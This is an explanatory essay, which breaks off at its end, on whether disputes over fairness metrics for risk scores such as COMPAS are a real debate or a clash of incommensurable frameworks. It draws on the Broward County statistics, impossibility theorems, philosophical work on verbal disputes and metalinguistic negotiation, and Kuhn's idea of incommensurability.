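# Disagreement over fairness in AI: one debate or incommensurable frameworks?

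## What do people disagree about when they call an algorithm unfair?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research in computer science, philosophy and law on when an institution can fairly rely on a computed prediction about a person. Banks use such predictions to decide on loans, employers to choose applicants, and American courts to decide whom to release before trial. Much of the field's work has gone into fairness metrics, which are statistical conditions that an algorithm's scores or decisions must meet across groups or individuals to count as fair. The philosopher Brian Hedden listed eleven of them in 2021, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*.

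An algorithm usually cannot meet several of the most popular fairness metrics at once, so two people can both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether it is fair. It is then unclear whether they are giving rival answers to one question or reasoning from frameworks so different that neither side's reasons count as reasons for the other. Most of the literature starts from a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend.

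### Scores, thresholds and errors

The American company Northpointe made COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The company had become Equivant by 2019, when *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* re-examined the data behind the dispute. The program uses the answers to 137 questions, which defendants give themselves or officials take from criminal records. The questions cover such things as whether a parent ever went to jail and how often the defendant got into fights at school, but not race. Northpointe keeps the exact calculation secret.

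COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a person is to commit a new crime. Someone then has to pick a threshold, a cut-off above which the score counts as a warning. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, so a person who treats both medium and high as a warning has put the threshold between 4 and 5. A human being makes the final decision, but the score can strongly influence it. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that set off the dispute, describes the case of Paul Zilly, who stole a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. Prosecution and defence had agreed on a plea deal, in which the prosecutor would recommend a year in county jail. The judge saw Zilly's scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, and said that without COMPAS it would probably have been 18 months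 originally.

Once there is a threshold, a prediction can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. If the score is above the threshold (call this a flag) and the person reoffends, that is a true positive. A flag on someone who does not reoffend is a false positive. A person without a flag who reoffends is a false negative, and one who does not is a true negative. Four proportions follow from these counts, and the whole dispute turns on them:

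- The base rate is the share of a group that in fact has the predicted outcome.
- The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by all the people who do not have the outcome.
- The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by all the people who do have it.
- The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the number of true positives divided by all the people with a flag.

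Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold flags more of the people who will reoffend, but also more of the people who will not.

### The metrics

A score is calibrated if people who receive the same score have the predicted outcome equally often, whatever their group. If 60% of black defendants who score 7 reoffend, then 60% of white defendants who score 7 should too. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration is an established standard in educational and psychological testing, where people describe a test that meets it as free from predictive bias.

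Predictive parity is the version of calibration for yes-or-no predictions. It requires that flagged people have the outcome equally often in every group, so that the positive predictive value (PPV) is the same. Scores can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity. Suppose that most flagged people in one group have scores of 5 and most in the other have scores of 9. Each score can then correspond to the same chance of the outcome in both groups, while flagged people in the second group have the outcome more often.

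Equalized odds requires false positive rates and false negative rates to be the same in every group. The computer scientists Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the term in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a looser condition, equal opportunity, which covers only the people with the good outcome. Under equal opportunity, borrowers who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in each group, but the condition places no requirement on how those who would default are treated. Equalized odds compares the predictions for people with the same outcome, whereas calibration compares the outcomes of people with the same prediction.

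Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires that the same share of each group receive the favourable decision, or the flag, regardless of actual outcomes. Hardt and colleagues objected that a bank could satisfy it by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. They also objected that when base rates differ, it rules out even a perfect predictor, since a tool that flagged all and only the future reoffenders would flag a larger share of one group. Chouldechova thought it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime, and left it out of the analysis.

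Individual fairness is defined without reference to groups. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) formalised the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Someone sets a distance between every two people, from 0 (alike for the purpose at hand) to 1 (entirely unlike), and the classifier may treat two people differently only up to that distance. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. What counts as fair treatment therefore depends almost entirely on who sets the distances. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose them or a civil rights organisation to propose them, and admitted that justifying the assumption that such a measure would be available was among the hardest parts of their approach.

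### What happened in Broward County

ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, opened its article *Machine Bias* (May 23, 2016) with two petty thefts in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black and had a juvenile record for misdemeanours, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them when the owner's mother came running. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. Borden's score for risk of reoffending was 8 and Prater's was 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for a warehouse burglary.

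Two cases prove little about a program that scores thousands of people, and the charge of bias rests on the statistics detailed in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people assessed before trial and matched them to later criminal records. They calculated error rates for the 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, in line with Northpointe's guide for practitioners. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag because, according to the same guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

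| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flag | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, no flag | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flag | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, no flag | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's case rests on the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have got a low score. The gap in false flags remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, with black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged. Criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Among people who had not reoffended, Chouldechova found that the odds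 of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, arguing that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups (the last row of the table). At this threshold, 63% of flagged black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. If anything, this small difference runs against the idea that the program exaggerated the risk of black defendants. Northpointe also accused ProPublica of neglecting the base rate, that is, of reading the error rates as if both groups had reoffended equally often. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* rejected this, saying that its statistical analysis had accounted for the difference in reoffending rates. That analysis compared defendants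 with the same criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending, and found black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score.

Three criminal justice researchers, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, sided with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluding that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased. They tested the scores for calibration, and the scores passed. ProPublica went over the data again and stood by its conclusions, as its *July 2016 Archive* (2016) records.

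The false positive rate that ProPublica reported divides false positives by the number of people who did not reoffend. On the Broward figures, that is 805 out of 1,795 for black defendants (45%) and 349 out of 1,488 for white defendants (23%). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes the false positive rate as false positives "out of the total number of people predicted to have the trait". That is a different quantity, 1 − PPV (positive predictive value), and it belongs to Northpointe's side of the argument. It comes to 805 out of 2,174 for black defendants (37%) and 349 out of 854 for white defendants (41%), so anyone who used that definition would find a small disparity in the opposite direction from ProPublica's.

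The philosopher Clinton Castro observes in *Just Machines* that both sides were right about the underlying facts, and that whether COMPAS is fair depends on which of their two standards, if either, captures what fairness is.

### Why the numbers could not all match

One might hope that a better program would satisfy everybody. It would not, and the reason takes a few lines of algebra. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who reoffend is pN, and the tool flags all of them except the false negatives:

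true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN

The PPV is the share of flags that are true, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones:

false positives = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR) × pN

To get the false positive rate, divide by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − p)N. The N cancels:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This is Chouldechova's equation, and it holds for any yes-or-no prediction about any group, whoever or whatever makes it. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the second and third factors are identical for both, and the false positive rates can differ only through p/(1 − p), the odds of reoffending. If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. The one real exception is a tool that never raises a false flag, because its false positive rate is zero in every group.

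Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, its PPV is 80% and its false negative rate is 20%. In the first group, 50 people will reoffend, and the tool flags 40 of them. Because 80% of flags are correct, it also flags 10 of the 50 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, 20 people will reoffend. The tool flags 16 of them, along with 4 of the 80 people who will not, a false positive rate of 5%. People who will not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both.

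Suppose we equalize error rates by raising the second group's false positive rate to 20%. The tool must now flag 16 of the 80 people who will not reoffend, along with the 16 it flags who will. This satisfies equalized odds but lowers the group's PPV from 80% to 50%. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 5% instead, while keeping its PPV at 80%, would mean missing 80% of the people in that group who reoffend. Chouldechova calculated the same trade-off for COMPAS. If black defendants had the same false positive rate and PPV as white defendants, their false negative rate would rise to around 70%. In at least some cases, Chouldechova preferred to give up equal PPVs, for instance by using a different threshold for each group.

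Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They used a strict form of calibration, in which a score is a probability that must be accurate in each group, so three in ten of the people who score 0.3 in each group must reoffend. Instead of equal error rates, they required that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who do not. They showed that all these conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

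The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of the people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend (ten people who score 0.3 contribute three reoffenders, and their scores sum to 3). Per head, this gives (1 − p)x + py = p, or

x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x = 0 and y = 1. The tool would then have to predict perfectly, giving 0 to everyone who will not reoffend and 1 to everyone who will. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

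Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates. In the example with equal error rates, the tool flags 50 people in one group and 32 in the other. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), researchers at the Dutch justice ministry, show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that when base rates differ, only a classifier that amounts to guessing at random can satisfy both conditions.

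All of this depends on the base rates being different, and the Broward base rates count arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police clear 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people in the "did not reoffend" rows may have reoffended without getting caught. If the police catch one group more often than the other, the table misstates the gap in base rates, and every rate in it could be wrong. The theorems would still hold, because they apply to whatever outcome people choose to measure, but they can't be used to determine whether that outcome was the right one.

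### A debate, or a clash

These proofs show that it is generally impossible to satisfy every fairness criterion at once, but both sides of the dispute can accept this without changing their positions. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* presented the proofs as a far-reaching critique of risk-score formulas. Kleinberg and colleagues drew the wider conclusion that, outside the special cases, any way of assigning risk is open to a natural complaint of bias, whether the risk is assigned by software or a human judge. They declined to recommend any metric.

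On one reading, the remaining disagreement is a debate over a single question, what makes a risk score fair, and the metrics are competing answers. The computer scientist Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues described the dispute this way in The Washington Post (2016), placing "a subtle ethical question" at its center. If they are right, each side should give the other reasons for its answer, and at least one side may be wrong about what fairness requires, even if its statistics are sound.

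On the other reading, the two sides hold clashing frameworks, and there is no shared question for the metrics to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry says that scholars in the field "often talk past one another" because they have not made clear what they take fairness to require. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica quoted the remark that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from a defendant's. In its strong form, this reading holds that each perspective has its own standard for what counts as a justification. Northpointe could then prove that its flags were equally reliable for both groups without saying anything relevant to the complaint of a defendant who was wrongly flagged.

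## When are two people answering the same question?

Whether the COMPAS dispute was a debate or a clash depends on whether the two sides were answering the same question. People can use the same word and still be answering different questions. If two people argue about how far it is to the bank, and one means the riverbank and the other means the place where they keep their money, they have nothing to settle. Philosophers have developed several tests for whether people share a question, mostly using cases much simpler than a risk score, and the tests sometimes give different results.

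### What both sides have to grant

A presupposition is something people must grant before a question can arise. The standard example comes from P. F. Strawson's *On Referring* (1950). If someone says that the king of France is wise, a listener who knows that France is a republic will not argue that the king is foolish. Strawson held that the remark is neither true nor false, because without a king the question of its truth does not arise. Two people can debate the king's wisdom only if both grant that he exists. If one of them does not, they can usually argue about whether he exists instead.

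R. G. Collingwood thought that this remedy sometimes fails. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), he argued that every question rests on a presupposition. Anyone who asks what a rope is for, for example, assumes that it is for something. Most presuppositions are relative, meaning that they are answers to earlier questions, which anyone who doubts them can reopen. Absolute presuppositions are not answers to any question. Collingwood's example was a pathologist who looks for the cause of a disease because he assumes that everything that happens has a cause, and who will probably lose his temper if someone asks how he knows. Collingwood concluded that absolute presuppositions are neither true nor false, since only answers can be. People who hold different ones would then be close to what later philosophers call deep disagreement, where the parties lack the shared background that ordinary argument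 needs. But the pathologist's anger is poor evidence that his presupposition is beyond argument. Most physicists have since found reasons to give up the idea that every event has a cause, at least for radioactive decay.

Legal argument may rest on a presupposition of this kind. *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* (Marques, 2017) describes the legal philosopher Kevin Toh's view that a judge who states what the law requires expresses acceptance of the legal system's most basic rule, which fixes what counts as law, and presupposes that the rest of the community accepts it too. On this view, two judges can argue about what a statute requires in a way that a judge and a revolutionary who rejects the whole system cannot.

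Robert Stalnaker treated presuppositions as something speakers share rather than something sentences have. *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Rudolph 2023) explains that his theory starts from the common ground, the assumptions that everyone in a conversation knows everyone to be making. The common ground leaves some possibilities open, and each accepted assertion removes those in which it is false. Suppose two friends do not know whether a shop is open or whether it has milk, which leaves four possibilities. If one says "It's open" and the other says "It's shut", each assertion removes two. Their disagreement consists in the two assertions together removing all four.

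Rudolph describes a kind of dispute that this model does not cover. Two people argue about whether Buffalo, New York, is in the American Midwest. Both know the city's location, industrial history and dialect, and both know that the official Midwest census region excludes New York. They have no factual possibilities left to remove, yet they disagree. Rudolph proposes treating each possibility as a pair of a world and an interpretation of the words. Call the agreed facts w, the census meaning of "Midwest" i₁ and a cultural meaning i₂. The conversation starts with two open pairs, (w, i₁) and (w, i₂). "Buffalo is in the Midwest" removes the first and its denial removes the second, so accepting both leaves nothing, as with the shop. The two speakers disagree about how to use the word.

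Whether a disagreement is factual or verbal therefore depends on what the speakers mean, not just on their words. If both meant to follow the census and one had misremembered the map, the same words would express a factual disagreement, and they could look up the answer.

### Take the word away

In a story by William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James answered that it depends on what you mean by "go round", and people have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish two senses of the phrase. The man goes round the squirrel in the sense that he is first north of it, then east, south and west, but not in the sense of passing its side and back, because he is never beside or behind it.

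David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, uses the story to define a verbal dispute. Two people have a verbal dispute over a sentence when they disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and their argument arises wholly from that disagreement. The word "wholly" excludes arguments like the one over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer. The two sides disagree about what Simpson did, so they apply "murderer" to different people, but they can mean exactly the same thing by it.

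The test for a verbal dispute has three steps:

1. Bar the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and that was part of what they were arguing about in the first place.
3. If there is one, the dispute was not merely verbal. If there isn't, it probably was.

Once James's company stop using the phrase "go round", they have nothing left to disagree about, because they agree about every position of the man and the squirrel. But two philosophers who disagree about whether we could have free will if earlier events fixed all our actions may still disagree without the term "free will". They may dispute whether anyone would be morally responsible for what they did, and can then repeat the test without "morally responsible". Similarly, two flatmates who argue about whether the kitchen is clean may agree about every spot of grease on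 the hob. Without the word "clean", they still disagree about whether somebody ought to wipe it before the guests arrive.

Chalmers acknowledges that some verbal disputes matter a great deal. A court may have to decide what counts as murder or marriage, and if the public comes to call a practice torture, its attitude to that practice will change. The test can also make a substantive dispute look verbal. The disagreement that remained in the kitchen was about what someone "ought" to do. If the flatmates bar that word too, and then "should" and "reason", they will soon have no words left to state their disagreement, but they may still disagree. Chalmers argues that some concepts are primitive, meaning that they can't be replaced with simpler ones. When a dispute involves such a concept, running out of words doesn't show that the dispute was verbal.

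### One concept, several conceptions

Another approach is to look for a meaning of the contested word that both sides share. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), divided the idea of justice into a constant part, treating like cases alike and different cases differently, and a varying part, the standard for deciding which cases are alike. John Rawls credited Hart with the distinction and made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as the distinction between a concept, the general idea that everyone shares, and a conception, a particular account of what that idea requires. For Rawls, the concept of justice is that institutions are just when they make no "arbitrary distinctions" between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a "proper balance" between competing claims to the advantages of social life. A conception of justice specifies which distinctions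 are arbitrary and which balance is proper. On this account, Rawls and a utilitarian are rivals because they give different specifications of the same concept.

Georg Brun, in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, agrees that this works for some disputes. Everybody knows that enfranchising people means giving them the right to vote, and they can then argue about age limits or residence. Brun doubts that it works for many others. In some cases, the supposed core is only a wider category. One theorist may be talking about direct democracy and another about representative democracy, and because both are forms of democracy, it is harder to notice that their subjects differ. In other cases, the dispute reaches the core itself. Theorists of freedom disagree even about the logical form of the basic idea, which might be that a person is free, is free from something, or is free from something to do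 something.

Brun's most damaging objection is that theorists often define the core while working out their own conception, so the definition may reflect parts of that conception that rivals will not accept. Rawls's critics Antony Flew and Wallace Matson rejected his definition and pointed out that justice traditionally means giving each person their due. Brun thinks it more charitable to read Rawls's definition as a proposal for how to use the word than as a failed attempt to describe ordinary usage. But a definition proposed by one side cannot be neutral ground for both.

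W. B. Gallie expected some disputes of this kind never to end, and thought them reasonable all the same. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), with democracy and art among the examples, he gave seven conditions for a concept to be essentially contested:

1. To apply the concept to something is to credit it with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is complex.
3. People can explain its worth by ranking its parts differently, and no ranking is absurd from the start.
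4. Changing circumstances can modify the concept in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and defends that use against theirs.
6. All sides trace the concept back to an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. Their competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish an essentially contested concept from one that is simply confused. The sixth gives the two sides a common subject by tracing their uses of the concept to a shared exemplar, but this tie can be loose. Gallie's exemplar for democracy was a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms directed against inequality, and politicians who agree on almost nothing can all claim to continue it.

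### A shared starting point

Brun proposes a shared starting point instead of a shared core. The proposal relies on reflective equilibrium, a method Nelson Goodman described for logic and Rawls for justice. A theorist begins with commitments, such as that Sweden is a democracy, North Korea is not, and democracies hold votes. The theorist then looks for a theory that accounts for them, revising the theory or the commitments where they conflict until they agree.

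To stop people from reaching agreement too easily, Brun requires that the theory have virtues such as simplicity and broad scope, and that the final commitments respect the initial ones. A theorist may drop an initial commitment, but only with a good explanation. Someone whose theory implied that a state is democratic whenever its ruler decides in the people's best interest might have a theory of good government, but they would have changed the subject. Within these limits, the word's meaning can change a great deal, much as physicists replaced "warm" and "cold" with a measurable temperature.

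On this account, two theorists can end up with different concepts of democracy without talking past each other, as long as they began in roughly the same place. Brun's test for a shared starting point, which comes from Rudolf Carnap, is "practical clarity", meaning that each can correctly predict how the other will use the word in most simple, ordinary cases. They don't need a definition or agreement about hard cases. They may then diverge because their purposes or background beliefs differ, or only because they dealt with the conflicts in a different order. In the last case, Brun says, each must admit that the other's position is as well justified as their own.

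That is a much more realistic picture of how people argue than one in which they start from an agreed definition. But two people can pass Brun's test and understand each other's words, yet have nothing to argue about except those words. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows that the naturalist Linnaeus excluded it for its lungs and warm blood. The two could easily predict each other's use of the word for cod, herring and horses, so they do not talk past each other. Yet Chalmers counts their dispute as verbal, because they need not disagree about anything except which animals to call fish.

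### The missionary and the cannibals

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. Both use a word for "good" to praise people, but the missionary applies it to the meek and gentle, and the cannibals to those who collect more scalps than average. (The stereotype is ugly, as philosophers who still use the case tend to note.) Hare argued that if "good" meant "does no murder" to the missionary and "collects many scalps" to the cannibals, they would not be disagreeing. But they plainly are, so the word must mean the same for both, and its meaning must lie in the praise rather than in the qualities each praises.

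Many philosophers have used the same argument to defend quite different theories of what moral words mean. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, break it into steps. The argument starts with two people who really disagree. What they literally say must therefore conflict. Such a conflict is very unlikely unless they mean the same thing by their words, so they must mean the same thing.

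Plunkett and Sundell reject the first "therefore". In one of their counterexamples, someone says that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and someone else says no, there are two. According to a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. The speakers still disagree, because one believes and conveys that there is exactly one proton and the other that there are exactly two. For Plunkett and Sundell, disagreement is a conflict between what people accept, whether beliefs or plans, however they put it into words.

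Plunkett and Sundell then apply this to cases where the words do differ in meaning. Two cooks taste the same chili, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes. They are settling how hot a dish has to be to count as spicy, which matters because nobody adds more chili powder to a dish that everyone has called spicy. On a sports radio show, callers argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. They all knew what the horse had won. Plunkett and Sundell take the callers to mean different things by "athlete", so that each says something true while also pushing for their own meaning. This is a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which speakers use a word in different senses and thereby argue over which sense it should have.

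In their more serious example, two speakers disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. The one who says it is follows the United Nations, which defines torture as the infliction of severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The one who says it isn't follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. Both may be right by their own definitions. Pointing this out wouldn't settle their disagreement, since how a state may treat its prisoners can depend on which definition it uses.

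This suggests a way to tell a metalinguistic negotiation from a simple misunderstanding. The philosopher Viktoria Knoll gives an example of a misunderstanding in which people use "billion" differently. Their dispute ends as soon as one of them explains that they meant a million million. Rudolph notes that a negotiation continues after each side knows what the other means.

The people involved may not see it as a negotiation, however. Rudolph's example is the *New York Times Magazine*'s 1619 Project, in which Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote that protecting slavery was one of the colonists' primary reasons for declaring independence from Britain. A group of historians demanded corrections and insisted that the errors were matters of "verifiable fact", while Hannah-Jones and the magazine's editor considered the disputed points matters of interpretation. Rudolph assumes that everyone agreed about which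 colonists had professed what, so the open question was how many colonists must have a motive before it counts as a primary reason of "the colonists". Rudolph thinks that in most cases like this the two sides are negotiating and one of them hasn't noticed. If so, asking people what they are arguing about will not always show whether they are answering the same question.

### How far negotiation goes

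Marques denies that metalinguistic negotiation can explain evaluative disagreement in general. Her main target is a later paper in which Sundell argued that disputes about beauty and taste could all be negotiations over words that are not evaluative. She argues that negotiation is not sufficient, because people can want to use a word in a certain way for the wrong kind of reason. She imagines a vain, ignorant and sexist art critic who has always refused to praise a certain painter's excellent work. After the painter seduces him, he calls her painting beautiful. His new usage serves his interests well but has nothing to do with the painting's aesthetic qualities. Unless the meaning of "beautiful" requires an aesthetic standard, people can negotiate over how to use the word without applying one.

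Marques also argues that a negotiation is not necessary. Two people who have never met and have no common project can disagree about whether a painting is beautiful without disagreeing about how to use the word. Marques cites experiments by Liao, McNally and Meskin (2016), which found that people do not adjust "beautiful" to the immediate situation as they do "tall" or "long".

The objection about the critic is the stronger of the two. Plunkett and Sundell allow that strangers can disagree, because they treat disagreement as a conflict between attitudes, which does not require a conversation. They can say that the strangers favour different concepts for the same role in their lives. But they still need to explain what makes a reason for choosing a concept aesthetic or moral, and the idea of a negotiation does not explain this. Their general claim is also more modest than the one Marques attacks.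 In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), they write that they have rarely tried to prove that a particular dispute is a negotiation. They need only show that it plausibly could be, because then real disagreement is not enough to establish shared meaning.

Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh, in *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, want to restore shared meaning as the default. Their first argument uses Plunkett and Sundell's own evidence, which is that two people can apply "torture" differently even when they agree on the facts. Plunkett and Sundell infer that the two mean different things by the word. They say the dispute continues because the speakers share an issue, which is what definition best serves the purposes for which we need the word. But the speakers will probably differ about those purposes too, since one may think first of human dignity and the other of national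 security. If differences in use are enough to show that they lack a common meaning, differences about purposes should be enough to show that they lack a common issue, in which case they don't disagree. Schroeter and colleagues admit that this only shows a gap in Plunkett and Sundell's account, because they themselves don't accept that such differences are enough.

Their positive argument is based on how people treat their own definitions. Suppose a lawyer declared that torture is the act of giving candy to prisoners. If people's words meant whatever they were disposed to apply them to, everything the lawyer said about torture on that definition would be true. Hardly anyone thinks of their own words this way. A lawyer who honestly believes that waterboarding is not torture can learn what it does to people and decide that the earlier view was a mistake, without describing this as a change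 of topic. Lawyers also defend their definitions with statutes and precedents, and they want the same definition to hold in every case in the jurisdiction. Schroeter and colleagues argue that an interpreter should give these habits of self-correction more weight than a speaker's current list of examples, and should therefore presume that the two sides mean the same thing. Their earlier paper, *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements* (2020), argues that people can think about the same legal topic without understanding it in the same way, if their thoughts are connected in the right way within a common practice.

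They also suspect that long negotiations over words are often dishonest. When US senators fought over whether education and care for the elderly were "infrastructure", both parties knew that the real issue was whether to pay for them, and honest speakers would have argued about that instead of the word.

This seems right about most courtrooms and less convincing about radio shows. Schroeter and colleagues concede that not much depends on "athlete" in the radio case, so people can stretch the word to suit the occasion. They also allow that the presumption fails when someone cares more about their own understanding of a word than about using it as others do. One therefore has to find out, case by case, whether each side would accept correction from the other.

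### What would count as evidence

Suppose two lawyers disagree about whether a courier who rides for a delivery app is the company's employee. One says yes, because the company sets the pay and the routes. The other says no, because the courier can log off at any time. Each account picks out different evidence that they share a question. (Gallie's conditions do not all fit, since being an employee is no great achievement, but the idea of a common exemplar carries over.)

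| Account | Evidence of a shared question | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | Both grant that the court may rule on the courier's status | One denies that the court has any authority here |
| Barred word | Without the word "employee", they still disagree about whether the company owes holiday pay | Without it, they agree about everything the company owes |
| Concept and conception | Both accept that an employee works for pay under someone's control, and differ over what control is | Every definition that suits one begs the question against the other |
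| Essentially contested concept | Both appeal to the same model, such as the factory worker whom early labour laws protected | They appeal to unrelated models |
| Shared starting point | Each can predict what the other will say about a factory worker and a visiting plumber | Each is surprised by the other's easy cases |
| Metalinguistic negotiation | They go on arguing after they have exchanged definitions, because the court's choice of definition has consequences | The argument ends once they have exchanged definitions |
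| Shared meaning by default | Each accepts that a precedent or an argument could show their own definition to be wrong | Each treats their own definition as true whatever anyone says |

The lawyers might well pass some of these tests and fail others. If they accept no common definition of "employee" but disagree about holiday pay, they share a question without sharing a concept of an employee. Persistence alone is weak evidence, because people also keep arguing when they are stubborn or paid to. Having them argue without the word "employee" is more informative, because it shows what question remains. Here that question is what the company owes the courier, and "owes" may be a word that nobody can replace with a simpler one. If so, it matters more whether either lawyer would accept correction, and what could correct them.

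## What would make two frameworks incommensurable?

The lawyers who argued about the courier share statutes and precedents by which either could be proved wrong. Some philosophers think that people can disagree without sharing a standard like that, and call the frameworks behind such a disagreement incommensurable.

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry, where it describes two lengths with no common measure. If the two short sides of a right-angled triangle are each a metre long, the long side is √2 metres, and no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both a short side and the long one. Yet we can still say that the long side is about 41% longer. People who apply the word to ideas tend to forget that two things can be incommensurable and still easy to compare.

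Philosophers make at least three different claims with it:

- Conceptual incommensurability: nobody can translate one framework's terms into another's without loss.
- Incommensurable standards: two frameworks have rival standards of justification, and there is no neutral standard by which to choose between them.
- Value incommensurability: two values have no common measure, even for someone who fully understands both.

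A single person torn between loyalty and honesty can face value incommensurability, so it does not show that two people's frameworks clash. Either of the other two kinds would show this. Those two are also independent of each other, since two people may understand each other fully and still disagree about what counts as a good reason.

### Kuhn's planets

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who made the word "incommensurable" famous, came to the idea in the 1940s as a graduate student in physics. Reading Aristotle, he kept finding passages that seemed like nonsense, and he could not believe that someone so extraordinary had written them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the text suddenly made sense once Kuhn understood a few central words differently. Aristotle's word for "motion" covered growth, decay and other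 kinds of change, as well as movement from place to place.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution always talk at least slightly at cross-purposes, and even wrote that they work in different worlds. They work in different paradigms, which are research traditions with their own concepts, methods and model solutions. When one paradigm replaces another, scientists change their minds about which problems they have to solve. Many people at first rejected Newton's theory because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, and followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any mechanics to explain this. Once Newton's theory was accepted, physicists dismissed the question as illegitimate, until general relativity answered it. Scientists' concepts change too. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, counted the sun as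 a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus reversed this.

Many readers concluded that, if Kuhn was right, scientists had no rational way to choose between theories. Kuhn denied this for the rest of his life and made his claim narrower and more precise. His late view was that two theories can't be fully translated into each other when they sort things into kinds in conflicting ways. He held that within one theory, kinds can nest, as dogs do within mammals, but cannot partly overlap. Suppose a Ptolemaic astronomer tries to add the Copernican kind "planet" to his vocabulary while keeping his own. Mars belongs to both kinds, the sun only to the old one and the earth only to the new one. The kinds partly overlap, and the laws that go with them lead him to expect conflicting things of the same object. He has to give up his old concept before he can say that planets orbit the sun, because under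 that concept the sun is a planet and would have to orbit itself.

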